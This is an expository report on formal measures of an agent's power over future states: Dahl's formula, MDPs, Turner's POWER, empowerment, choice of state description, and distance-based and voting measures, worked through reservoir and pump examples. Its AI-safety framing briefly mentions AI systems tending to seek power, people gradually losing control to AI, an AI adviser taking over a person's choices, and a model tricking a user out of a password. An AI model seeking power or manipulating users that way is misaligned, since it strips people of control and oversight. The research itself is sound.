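# Formal measures of power over possible future states of the world

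## What a measure of power needs before it can be computed

A formal measure of power is a mathematical rule for comparing how much control different positions give an agent over how the world turns out. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a government or a computer program. The rule takes a description of what the agent can do from a given position and returns a number or a place in a ranking.

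Political scientists were writing formulas for power by the 1950s. Much of the present interest comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons for this interest. First, for a wide range of goals, agents that pursue their goals well tend to acquire power, so people need a way to measure power to notice an AI system amassing it. Second, people may lose control to AI systems gradually, through transfers that each look unremarkable, so somebody has to track the power people still have.

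Both reasons depend on "power" having a meaning precise enough to compute. The ordinary word covers several things that a formula has to distinguish, and even with a settled definition, computing a number requires a model of the world.

### Ability, exercise and luck

On the dispositional view, power is a disposition, a property that concerns what would happen under certain conditions. Fragility is another, since an untouched glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins its account of abilities with properties of this kind. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes the dispositional view from the philosopher Sattarov, describes power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures that ability with a quantity called POWER. The political theorist Steven Lukes goes further in a remark quoted in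 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). He calls power a potentiality "that may never be actualized", so a president who never vetoes a bill still has the veto.

A measure of power has to cover everything the agent could have done, so a record of what it did is not enough. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) makes this distinction for empowerment, the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into later states. "Potential" empowerment measures the control an agent could have from a state, and "effective" empowerment measures the control its actual policy uses. Someone who has a panel of working levers but always pulls the same one has high potential empowerment and no effective empowerment.

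Getting what one wants is not proof of power either. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between luck, "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness, the increase in that probability when one does try. For Barry, an actor has more power the more opposition it could overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico will get what it wants more often, which makes it luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

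The line between luck and power is harder to draw in practice than in the definition. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, held that capitalists in a capitalist democracy are "systematically lucky", since governments that want re-election look after business unprompted. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on business as usual, and that an advantage that recurs year after year is hard to call luck. Their objection concerns where power comes from and doesn't undermine Barry's arithmetic. To respect both, a model must show how the agent's options affect the outcome and allow for ways of affecting it that don't look like deliberate intervention.

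In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) formally requires that a measure of power track the ability to change outcomes, rather than the value of the outcomes already within reach. For example, a passenger on a train to a lovely town has a good future but no control over it.

### Power over outcomes and power over persons

So far the object of power has been outcomes, but much of political science studies power over other agents. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) describes two rival traditions. In one, which runs from Thomas Hobbes to Peter Morriss, power is an agent's capacity to bring about states of affairs. The other tradition treats power as a relation between agents, one of whom has power over another. Its classic modern statement is the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition in *The Concept of Power*.

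Dahl starts with two people in the street. A man on a corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do, as they would have done anyway. A policeman at a junction where most traffic goes straight ahead orders it to turn, and it turns. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because only he gets them to do something they would not otherwise do. To make this exact, let A be the person with power and B the respondent, let w be some act of A's, and let x be a response of B's. Dahl defines the amount of A's power as

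M = P(x, if A does w) − P(x, if A does not do w).

M is the change that A's act makes to the probability of B's response. In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 0.01, so the professor has no power over Jones's reading by means of polite requests. A threat to fail Jones in the course raises the chance to 0.99, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M reaches its maximum of 1 when A always gets B to do something B would never do otherwise. M can also be negative. If a son would stay at home unasked but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, the father has what Dahl calls negative power.

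One can read M in Dahl's formula as the size of an ability that nobody uses, because the formula compares two conditional probabilities, and both have values even if the professor never makes the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, however, classes Dahl among those who define power by its actual exercise.

M is hard to use for comparisons because it applies to one act and one response, and Dahl could find no satisfactory way to combine different responses and different respondents. For example, he can get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the people who park near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thinks we can't say which of them has more power until somebody decides that students in class and drivers at the kerb are comparable, and that decision depends on the purpose of the research. The most cautious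 rule he considers credits A with the wider scope only if A can evoke every response that B can and at least one more. This is an early form of what later sections call an inclusion order, a ranking in which one position has more power than another if it makes available everything the other does and more.

Dahl also had trouble estimating influence from records. He and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by how much the Senate's decisions varied with each senator's position. Lacking better data, they treated each roll-call vote as evidence of the position the senator had held beforehand. By this method, a senator with no influence who guesses which side will win and votes with it ranks near the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Observed agreement between an agent and the world doesn't by itself show whether the agent influenced the outcome or only matched it.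 This is a good reason for formal measures to start with a model that specifies the effect of each action.

Such a model narrows the gap between the two traditions. If its description of the world includes what Jones does over the holidays, then "Jones reads the book" is an outcome like any other, and M is the difference that one act makes to its probability. Abizadeh argues that power over outcomes is basic, and that power over persons is not even the whole of social power, since people also achieve things with others' help. Some philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry think that power over outcomes and power over persons are different concepts and that nobody should try to merge them. A model builder need not settle this dispute, as long as the states record everything about people that matters to the comparison.

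Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, also challenges the idea of making a difference, defending the view that one can play a causal role in an outcome without being decisive. Suppose three committee members all vote for a motion that needs two votes. The motion passes because of their votes, but no member could have changed the result alone, so Dahl's formula, with the other two votes held fixed, gives each of them zero. Zero is correct for predicting what a member could have changed alone, but it looks wrong for assigning responsibility.

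### The parts of a model

The models behind most measures of power share a small set of terms. A water pump that somebody operates from day to day is enough to introduce them.

A state is a complete description of the situation within the model. The pump has two states, "working" and "broken", which make up the state space. An action is something the operator can choose in a state, such as running a working pump at full speed or half speed. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose that full speed breaks the pump by the next morning with probability 0.1, that half speed never breaks it, and that a broken pump stays broken. States, actions and transition probabilities form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances for tomorrow depend only on today's state and action. If the pump's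 accumulated wear also mattered, the state would have to include it.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation it may meet, such as "full speed whenever the pump works". *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a policy as a possibly randomised rule, so choosing between the two speeds by coin toss each morning is also a policy.

A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, and the agent collects this reward at every step. For the pump, the reward could be the water pumped in a day, in thousands of litres, which is 10 at full speed, 6 at half speed and 0 when the pump is broken. To add up rewards over an endless future, the model multiplies the reward t days ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy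 is the expected total of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, always running at half speed has the value 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Full speed gives 10 on each day that the pump survives, and since it survives each day with probability 0.9, the value is 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 52.6. Half speed is therefore better when γ = 0.9, but full speed is better when γ = 0.5, at about 18.2 against 12, because an operator who cares mainly about the next day or two has little reason to spare the pump.

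The occupancy measure of a policy separates what the agent makes happen from how much anyone wants it. It is the discounted share of time that the policy makes the world spend in each state, or in each pair of state and action. For a state s and an action a,

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × P(state s and action a at time t).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution, as *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) notes. Under the full-speed policy with γ = 0.9, the pump's discounted share is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, for "working" and about 0.47 for "broken". Under the half-speed policy, the share for "working" is 1. Turner and colleagues leave out this factor, so their shares add up to 1/(1 − γ), which only changes the scale when γ is fixed.

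To compute a policy's value from its occupancy measure, we multiply each share by its reward, add the results, and divide by 1 − γ. For the full-speed policy, 0.526 × 10/0.1 again gives 52.6. Oberman's account of power relies on this linear relationship between value and occupancy. It means that all the occupancy measures an agent can produce, taken together, determine how well the agent could do under every possible reward function. We can therefore study the agent's control over the future without first choosing a reward function. An agent's reachable set is the collection of states, or of distributions over states, that it can bring about from its current state. A pump failure reduces the operator's possible futures from many to exactly one.

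Some writers prefer a model that ends. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees, in which the agent passes through choice points and chance points until it reaches a final outcome. A strategy is a policy for the whole tree. It gives each final outcome a probability, and this distribution is called a lottery. If the operator runs the pump at full speed for two days and then stops, the lottery is 0.81 for a working pump and 0.19 for a broken one. A utility function gives each final outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. Tarsney assumes that agents choose the lottery with the highest expected utility, and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption", though it does not limit what the agents want.

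The terms vary slightly between papers. Oberman's "utility" is a function of state and action whose value the agent collects each round, so it corresponds to what the other MDP papers call reward.

### A reservoir and two controllers

One example small enough to work out by hand can illustrate all the measures. An engineer has to choose which of two controllers to install at a town's reservoir. Whoever operates the controller picks a setting only once, and the water then settles permanently at 0, 1 or 10 metres.

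The wide controller has three settings, each aimed at a different level. A setting produces its intended level with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. The exact controller has two settings. One produces 0 metres with certainty and the other produces 1 metre with certainty, so the controller cannot produce 10 metres. Each row of the table is a lottery.

| Controller and setting | 0 metres | 1 metre | 10 metres |
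|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, aimed at 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wide, aimed at 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wide, aimed at 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Exact, set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact, set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An operator may also choose a setting at random, which adds mixtures of these rows to the options. Under any mixture, the wide controller's chance of each level stays between 0.2 and 0.6, and the exact controller's chance of 10 metres stays at zero.

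The example can be modelled as either a decision tree or an MDP. The decision tree has a single choice followed by a single chance event. The MDP has one starting state, before anyone has touched the controls, and three final states that the water never leaves. Because the level settles after one step, the occupancy measure gives the starting state a share of 1 − γ and divides the remaining γ among the levels in proportion to their probabilities in the lottery. With γ = 0.9, aiming the wide controller at 10 metres gives shares of 0.1 to the starting state, 0.18 each to 0 and 1 metres, and 0.54 to 10 metres.

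Nothing so far shows which controller gives its operator more power. The wide controller lets its operator influence every water level but guarantee none of them, while the operator of the exact controller can choose with certainty between an empty reservoir and a nearly empty one. People who look at the table tend to have an opinion about which position is more powerful, but that opinion depends on judgements such as whether one metre of water counts as different from none, or whether a 60 per cent chance of doing something counts as being able to do it.

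### The choices in order

Whoever builds the model first has to choose its states. Using three water levels is a choice, since the same reservoir could have a state for every centimetre, or only two states, "low" (0 or 1 metres) and "full". The model cannot measure anyone's power over things the states leave out, such as the temperature of the water or the mood of the town.

The next choice is whether to specify distances between states. A list of states does not show that 0 and 1 metres are close together and 10 metres is far from both. The builder can add this information with a metric, which is a rule that gives the distance between any two states. Without a metric, the measure treats all differences as equal, which is also an assumption, though an easy one to overlook.

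The third matter is how to handle uncertainty about the future, which already arises with the wide controller. One option is to keep the probabilities and compare lotteries. Another is to use a determinised model, which treats the intended or most likely result of each action as certain. In such a model, a setting that hits its level six times in ten counts as always hitting it.

The measure must then combine many possible futures into one overall judgment. Oberman compares a wealthy but housebound person with a poor but mobile one. Each can do things the other can't, and a ranking may properly leave them unranked. To rank every pair, whoever builds the measure has to supply weights. POWER gets them from a probability distribution over reward functions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts instead from axioms about how to combine a person's chances of attaining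 various goals. One axiom makes power rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Someone who values breadth of choice might well reject this preference for reliability.

Fifth, a measure of power needs an assumption about how other agents behave. The table gives fixed probabilities for a miss by the wide controller, as if the weather caused it. Suppose instead that a neighbour with a sluice gate upstream causes the miss and can choose which wrong level the town gets. The rows of the table then no longer describe what the operator can bring about, because that depends on what the neighbour does. In Oberman's model, a person partly follows an AI system's advice, and the futures the person can induce are undefined until the model specifies the system's messages. Oberman therefore counts only what the person can guarantee whatever the messages are.

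Last, a measure has to suit its purpose. One meant to predict whether AI systems will seek power has to match what such systems would pursue, and one meant to protect people's power has to track something those people have reason to care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that reasonable candidates can disagree. They compared empowerment with a measure of how reliably a person could attain each of a set of goals, and with a measure of how much the person's behaviour reveals about the goal. In simulations of random one-step environments, the scores correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time. They also prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to the person's goals, even when another interface would let the person attain every goal.

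## Choosing what counts as a state of the world

The simplest measure of power is the number of states an agent can bring about. At the reservoir, that number is 3 with the wide controller and 2 with the exact one, so by this measure the wide controller gives its operator more power.

The count depends on what "bring about" means. Turner and colleagues call a state reachable if an action can lead to it with any positive probability. By that definition, the wide controller still scores 3, but so would a faulty one stuck at a single setting, since every setting can produce every level. The faulty controller's operator would have no choices but would still score higher than the exact controller's operator. Counting only the levels an operator can aim at avoids this problem, so this report assumes a determinised model from here on.

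Some measures use the logarithm of the count, because logarithms add across independent choices. If the operator of the wide controller also had a second gate with four positions, there would be 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 4. For the reservoir alone, the logarithm is about 1.58 bits for the wide controller and 1 bit for the exact one. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani show in *Empowerment* (2013) that when each action has one certain result, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Taking the logarithm never changes which of two counts is larger, so it doesn't correct for a badly chosen list of states.

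### Splitting and merging states

Suppose the exact controller comes with a paint sprayer that can recolour the gate, but only when the reservoir is empty. In every other case the gate stays red. A model builder can describe this equipment in several ways.

| States in the description | Wide controller | Exact controller |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0 or 1 metres); full | 2 | 1 |
| Empty; not empty | 2 | 2 |
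| 0 metres; 1 metre; 10 metres | 3 | 2 |
| 0 with a red gate; 0 with a blue gate; 1 metre; 10 metres | 3 | 3 |
| The same, plus 0 with a green gate | 3 | 4 |

Every row is accurate, since the operator of the exact controller can do something with the gate that the other operator cannot. But the count gives a choice of paint the same weight as ten metres of water, so two colours produce a tie and three put the exact controller ahead. If both operators could choose between two colours at every level, the counts would double to 6 and 4, and the ranking would not change. Splitting states changes the ranking only when it adds more to one position than to the other.

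The theorems about POWER share this dependence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that, in these theorems, one position offers at least as many options as another if its possible futures include all of the other's, possibly after swapping the names of some states. With three colours of paint, we can swap "10 metres" with "0 with a blue gate". The exact controller's options then include a copy of all the wide controller's options, plus "0 with a green gate". The theorem then implies that the exact controller has at least as much POWER under most ways of assigning rewards to states. The swap is legitimate only if a reward is as likely to depend on the paint as on the water.

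*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that, when states are continuous, an agent's position can have unbounded empowerment while giving it almost no ability to adapt to a continuous reward, meaning one that changes little when the state changes little. An operator who could set the water to any of a million levels within the same millimetre would have about 20 bits of empowerment, but the choice of level would make little difference to such a reward.

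Descriptions can also be too coarse. Oberman gives an example in which an AI adviser gradually takes over a person's choices while the task stays in one state. A measure based only on the next state gives the adviser zero influence, even when the person follows every piece of advice. Oberman therefore measures influence on the action and the next state together. Merging 1 metre with 10 metres in the reservoir similarly hides the one thing that only the wide controller can do.

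### When every history is its own state

A builder who keeps splitting states eventually records everything that has happened, so each history is its own state. Two different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, and the possible futures form a tree. If the agent has b actions at each step and n steps to go, the tree has bⁿ endpoints, with bⁿ⁻¹ below each first action. With three actions and five steps, there are 243 endpoints, 81 below each first action. No first action therefore gives more power than another, and the same holds at every later step.

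This happens even when an action is clearly destructive. In a simplified version of the earlier pump example, full speed always breaks the pump, and the operator presses either "half speed" or "full speed" on each of ten mornings. If the only states are "working" and "broken", pressing "half speed" on the first morning leaves both final states reachable, while pressing "full speed" leaves only "broken". If the state also includes a log of button presses, pressing buttons on a broken pump still changes the log, so 2⁹ = 512 final states remain reachable whether or not the operator breaks the pump on the first morning.

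*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) distinguishes the number of states an agent can reach from the number of action sequences that lead to each state. In most models, many sequences end in the same state. If each sequence ends in a different state, counting states is the same as counting sequences, and the result depends on how many actions are available, not on what they do.

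Alexander Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that in a fully reversible world, where every state can be reached from every other, POWER is the same everywhere for an agent that does not discount the future. The number of states reachable in unlimited time is also the same everywhere. Over long periods, then, a count can distinguish two positions only if some actions rule out states that others leave available. The description of states has to capture those losses without also capturing every trivial act.

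### Turner's reply: the agent's design fixes the model

A user named ofer made the tree argument against POWER on the online forum LessWrong. It applies when POWER averages over goals that draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. In a tree with equal branching, the futures below any two states at the same depth have the same shape, so the two states have equal POWER. ofer's example was a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, all the student's choices at a given time lead to equal POWER, whether the student enrols at a university or drops out.

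Turner (username TurnTrout) at first called this a strange way to model the student. In *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Turner wrote that "really weird modelling choices" can make POWER give weird results, and that the theorems also cover rewards that are not independent across states. ofer replied that such results don't require weird modelling choices. If a state gave the location of every atom, different action sequences would always produce different states.

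Turner then wrote a fuller reply, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, which appears on his website as *MDPs are not subjective*. His example is the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can kill the player and end the game. A living player can reach many more states than a dead one, so most reward functions favour staying alive. A sceptic might object that the "game over" state is really five googolplex different states, which would make dying the choice with more options. Turner replies that engineers who train a system to play Pac-Man have to decide what it receives as its state, such as the image on the screen, and what it can output as an action. Those two encodings, together with the way the game works, determine the MDP. The sceptic's objection is therefore a claim about an actual encoding, and Turner calls it "falsifiable and false".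 He grants that if the encoding did distinguish so many ways of being dead, optimal players would tend to die.

One commenter objected that this only moves the choice to whoever designs the interface. Pac-Man could be given three states: the start, death by ghost, and survival. Death and survival would then each have one final state. Turner answered that he did not think one encoding was correct for every problem, but that a prediction about a particular system has to use that system's encoding.

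Language models are a good test of that answer. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on a method for training them, describes two widely used MDPs. In the token-level MDP, each action is one token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. In the response-level MDP, the state is the prompt, the whole response is a single action, and the process ends after one step. Both describe the same network producing the same text, so the system's design does not by itself determine a single MDP.

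The token-level MDP is also the kind of tree ofer had in mind. Both *From r to Q* (2024) and *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) define the next state as the existing text plus the new token. If the vocabulary has V tokens and responses have a fixed length of n tokens, every first token leaves Vⁿ⁻¹ possible responses. A count of states therefore gives every first token the same score, as does POWER with independent rewards, even if one of those tokens begins an attempt to trick the user into handing over a password.

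Turner accepted a result of this kind when he and ofer discussed a chatbot salesperson whose state is the text of the conversation. In that model, nothing the customer does can stop the chatbot from producing text, so the chatbot cannot gain or lose power. The branches would not be equal if the model let people switch the chatbot off. Turner also distinguished ofer's log from a security camera. An agent can't affect what the camera records after it has been destroyed, but the log keeps recording the agent's choices as if it still existed.

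This answer works well for death and shutdown but poorly for lesser losses. The operator of the broken pump is alive and can still press buttons. Someone who has lost a job and a house can still write in a diary. A sufficiently detailed description of the state would include those acts, and a count would give them as much weight as the acts these people can no longer perform.

The reply also runs into trouble when agents cannot observe the whole state of the world. Turner applies the Markov assumption to what the agent sees. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) models agents built on language models as acting on their full history of observations, actions and rewards, because they cannot observe the underlying state. Treating this history as the state restores Turner's assumption, but it also brings back much of the original problem, because distinct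 histories never merge.

Turner's reply suits predictions about a particular machine, whose builders supply the list of states. Measuring the power of people, such as a reservoir operator or a citizen, is harder still, because no engineer has chosen their encoding and the list has to come from somewhere else.

### Giving the state parts

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection in a review of Turner's work. A plain MDP treats the state of the whole world as a single object with no parts. Any action that changes anything leads to a different state, and the model has no built-in way to express that the change was small. This makes it hard to describe resources, two agents competing for them, or which parts of the world an agent controls. In the reservoir example, "0 with a red gate" and "0 with a blue gate" are as different from each other as either is from "10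 metres", because the list of states does not show that they share a water level.

The usual fix is to describe a state as a set of variables, such as the water level and the colour of the gate, with a rule for how each variable affects the others. *On the Relationship Between Structure in Natural Language* notes that several classes of MDP have different amounts of structure. Wentworth prefers a network of variables, some of which are decisions. He illustrates it with strategy games, where players can build, move and destroy units and buildings given enough time. Over a long game, the details of units and buildings matter less than a few resource totals, which limit what a player can build later. Agents that want to influence distant parts of the world will therefore compete for the few nearby variables that affect those parts.

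With this structure, a builder can disregard the paint without asking what anyone wants, because the gate's colour affects nothing downstream, while the water level affects the whole town. The argument assumes that distant effects pass through a few variables, and the builder has to define "distant" and supply the rules that connect the variables. It also assumes that nearby details don't matter for their own sake, but someone who wants a blue gate loses something if the gate can only be red, whatever happens downstream. Turner agreed that a more detailed theory should probably depend on how the state divides into parts, though he liked having a measure that depends only on the environment's dynamics. Wentworth's review offers a direction for research but no formula for scoring the two controllers.

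### Goals that depend on features

Turner later took up the problem from the side of goals. Real designers do not assign a separate reward to each of a trillion states. They reward things that they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns in football. The simplest version gives each state s a short list of features f₁(s), f₂(s), … and makes the reward a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

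States with the same features then always have the same reward, however many of them there are.

In Turner's example, an agent on a small grid can go left, where there are two final squares, or right, where there are three. Both final squares on the left have triangles on them, and those on the right have circles or stars. If rewards depend only on the shape, the agent does best by ending on the shape with the greatest weight. For any three different weights, two thirds of the rearrangements among the shapes put the greatest on the circle or the star, so at least two thirds favour going right. When every square could have its own reward, Turner could guarantee only that at least half of the rearrangements favour going right.

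Using features also deals with the action log. Suppose an agent's goals depend only on whether the pump works. Adding a log of button presses multiplies the states but doesn't change those goals, so breaking the pump still leaves one outcome that matters to them instead of two. Turner made the same point to ofer about unrolling a model into a tree: if the goals carry over unchanged, so do the agent's best choices. Equality appears only when somebody draws new rewards that depend on the log as much as on everything else.

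Some sets of features, however, allow no conclusion about which option agents tend to prefer. In another of Turner's grids, the features are the agent's coordinates. Going left leads to a final square at (−1, −1) and going right leads to one at (1, 1). An agent with positive weights on both coordinates goes right, an agent with negative weights on both goes left, and swapping the two weights never changes an agent's direction. Very coarse features can also weaken a conclusion. Turner mentions a case with two features in which incentives of 1,000 to 1 in favour of survival could shrink to an even split.

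The reservoir example shows how much the count of outcomes depends on the choice of features. If the only feature is the water level, the wide controller offers three distinct outcomes and the exact controller two, regardless of the paint. If the only feature is whether the reservoir is empty, both controllers offer two. These results match the table because a list of features is itself a description of the world at a chosen level of detail. Using features lets the builder keep a detailed model for predicting what happens and a simpler one for deciding what matters.

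Someone still has to supply the features. A trained AI system may end up pursuing something its designers never rewarded, so the reward they specify, though the obvious source of features, may be the wrong one. Turner has since warned that treating reward functions as a trained system's goals is a serious mistake. For people, the features have to come from what they care about, but they may disagree about that or be unable to list it.

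### A check that anyone can run

A simple test can show whether a measure depends on an arbitrary choice of states. The analyst adds a detail that nobody affected cares about to the description, gives control over it to only one of the positions being compared, and computes the measure again. If the ranking changes, it depended on the choice of description. Giving both positions control over the detail is a weaker test, since this often raises both scores together.

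Counting states fails this check at the reservoir once there are three colours of paint. POWER also fails if each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The highest of k such rewards has an expected value of k/(k + 1), so with no choice of paint the wide controller scores 3/4 and the exact one scores 2/3. A second colour raises the exact controller's score to 3/4, and a third raises it to 4/5. If the rewards depend only on the water level, the scores stay at 3/4 and 2/3 however many colours there are.

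The check works only if nobody cares about the detail. If the gate is a listed monument that must stay red, its colour belongs in the description, and a change in the ranking would not show a flaw in the measure.

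## Measuring how far apart states are: norms and other distances

Even with a well-chosen list of states, counting them gives an operator the same score for moving the water by one metre as for moving it by ten. Economists faced the same problem in ranking sets of options by how much freedom of choice they give. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, starts from a 1990 theorem by Pattanaik and Xu, who showed that ranking sets by their number of options is the only ranking that satisfies three conditions. The first is that all sets with a single option are equal, since they offer no choice. The second is that two options give more freedom than either one alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they rank against each other. By the first condition, having only a train is equal to having only a blue car. By the third, the sets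 stay equal if we add a red car to both, so a choice between a train and a red car gives no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. Pattanaik and Xu concluded that the third condition must be dropped, because it ignores how much the new option differs from the old ones.

### What a metric and a norm assume

A metric, which gives the distance d(x, y) between any two states x and y, has to satisfy four axioms:

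- d(x, x) = 0, so a state is at no distance from itself.
- d(x, y) > 0 if x and y are different states.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), so the distance is the same in both directions.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct route.

For the reservoir, the difference in depth is a metric. The distance between depths of 0 and 1 metres is 1, and the distance between 0 and 10 metres is 10.

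A norm needs more structure. Each state must be a vector, meaning a list of numbers such as the depth and temperature of the water, so that we can subtract one state from another. The norm then gives every difference v a length ‖v‖, under three axioms:

- ‖v‖ > 0, unless v is zero, in which case ‖v‖ = 0.
- ‖cv‖ = |c| × ‖v‖ for any number c, so doubling a change doubles its size.
- ‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖, so two changes made together are never larger than the sum of their separate sizes.

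Every norm provides a metric, d(x, y) = ‖x − y‖, but many metrics don't come from a norm. Using a norm assumes that distance depends only on the difference between two states, so raising the water from 0 to 1 metre is as large a change as raising it from 9 to 10. It also assumes that distance scales with the size of the change, so a rise of ten metres is ten times as large as a rise of one. Both assumptions may seem obvious to an engineer but not to a resident whose drinking water comes entirely from the first metre.

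### Displacement, diameter and volume

In a determinised model, let R be the agent's reachable set, and let z be the default future, the state that results if the agent does nothing. With vectors and a norm we can define three measures:

- The largest displacement is the maximum of ‖x − z‖ over all x in R.
- The diameter is the maximum of ‖x − y‖ over all x and y in R.
- The volume is the length, area or volume of R, depending on how many coordinates the states have.

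At the reservoir they give the following results.

| Measure | Wide controller | Exact controller |
|---|---|---|
| Number of levels | 3 | 2 |
| Diameter | 10 | 1 |
| Largest displacement if the default is 0 metres | 10 | 1 |
| Largest displacement if the default is 10 metres | 10 | 10 |
| Volume (here, length) | 0 | 0 |

The wide controller leads by ten to one in diameter, compared with three to two in the count. Displacement gives the same ten-to-one ratio if the reservoir is empty by default. If it is full by default, the operators tie, because both can make the largest possible change by emptying it. The lengths are zero because isolated points have no length. If each operator could hold the water at any level between its own extremes, the lengths would be 10 and 1.

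Displacement can also be large when the agent has no choice. If a jammed controller holds a reservoir at 10 metres, and the reservoir would otherwise be empty, the displacement is 10 and the diameter is 0. If the agent can also choose to do nothing, so that z belongs to R, the diameter is at least as large as the largest displacement and, by the triangle inequality, at most twice as large.

Adding trivial details to the description of the states affects the diameter much less than the count. Suppose the builder treats a change in the gate's colour as equivalent to one centimetre of water and adds it to the difference in depth. The exact controller's diameter then rises only from 1 to 1.01, however many colours it offers. But this works only if the builder recognises that the colour is trivial and gives it a small distance.

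The diameter's main weakness is that it depends only on the two most distant options. Rosenbaum (2000), in *On Measuring Freedom*, argues that freedom should be understood as the range of actions open to a person, and van Hees reports that he measures this range by the maximum distance between two options. Marlies Ahlert proposed using the convex hull instead, which fills in everything between the options. Van Hees objects to both measures with an example about free speech, in which opinions lie on a line from left to right. A country that permits only the two extreme opinions scores as high as one that permits those two and many in between. It even scores higher than a country that permits everything except the far right. Ahlert accepted the first result, arguing that the extreme opinions are the main factors in this kind of freedom. Rosenbaum acknowledged a problem and considered including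 the number of options in the measure.

Averaging over options doesn't straightforwardly fix this. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, report that Du and colleagues used a stand-in for a person's empowerment based on the variance of the final states that random actions lead to. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it requires states that we can add and subtract. If the operators choose their settings at random in the determinised model, the variance is about 20.2 for the wide controller and 0.25 for the exact one. But if the wide controller loses its 1-metre setting, its variance rises to 25, so an operator would gain power, on this measure, by losing an option. Heitzig and Potham's own measure doesn't use distances, because it represents a person's possible goals as sets of states.

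### Power as a shift in the outcome

Models of voting often give outcomes a scale from the start. Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, treat policies as points in a space and measure a voter's power by how far the policy would shift if the voter acted differently. This lets a voter's effect vary by degree, whereas in a yes-or-no vote it is either 0 or 1. In a footnote, they require outcomes to have a "cardinal meaning", so that differences between them have sizes. They leave outcomes that we can only rank or name to future work.

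Napel and Widgrén mainly criticise an earlier index by Steunenberg and colleagues, which also uses a norm. That index takes the average Euclidean distance between the policy a player wants and the policy that results, and assigns the player more power when the distance is smaller. Napel and Widgrén give the example of some boys who decide each afternoon what to play. The leader proposes an activity and the others vote. The leader's little brother then joins the group without a vote. Because the brothers often want the same thing, the little brother usually ends up closer to his favourite activity than the boys who vote, so the index assigns him more power than them. In Barry's terms, the index counts the little brother's luck as power. A measure of power has to use the distance between outcomes the agent can choose among, not the distance from the actual outcome to the one it wants.

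Napel and Widgrén's alternative measures a voter's power by how much the outcome shifts when that voter's preference changes slightly. Suppose three councillors choose a water level by simple majority, so the middle preference wins. One wants 2 metres and another wants 5. If the third wants 3 metres, the level will be 3, and a slight change in that preference would shift the level by the same amount, so the third councillor's power is 1. If the third wants 8 metres, the level will be 5, and a slight change in preference would not affect it, so the power is 0. In both cases, the third councillor could have obtained any level from 2 to 5 metres by voting differently, which is a range of 3 metres.

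The range is a diameter. Napel and Widgrén mention a version of it as a reasonable measure before anything is known about preferences, but they call it coarse because in yes-or-no votes it can only distinguish voters who sometimes matter from voters who never do. The rate of change has the advantage of not depending on units when there is a single scale, since it divides metres by metres. Analysts can also average it over possible preferences. In one of Napel and Widgrén's examples, an agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to five voters, four of whom must accept. If all preferences are equally likely, the setter's average power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. With several policy dimensions, the analyst also has to choose the direction in which preferences change.

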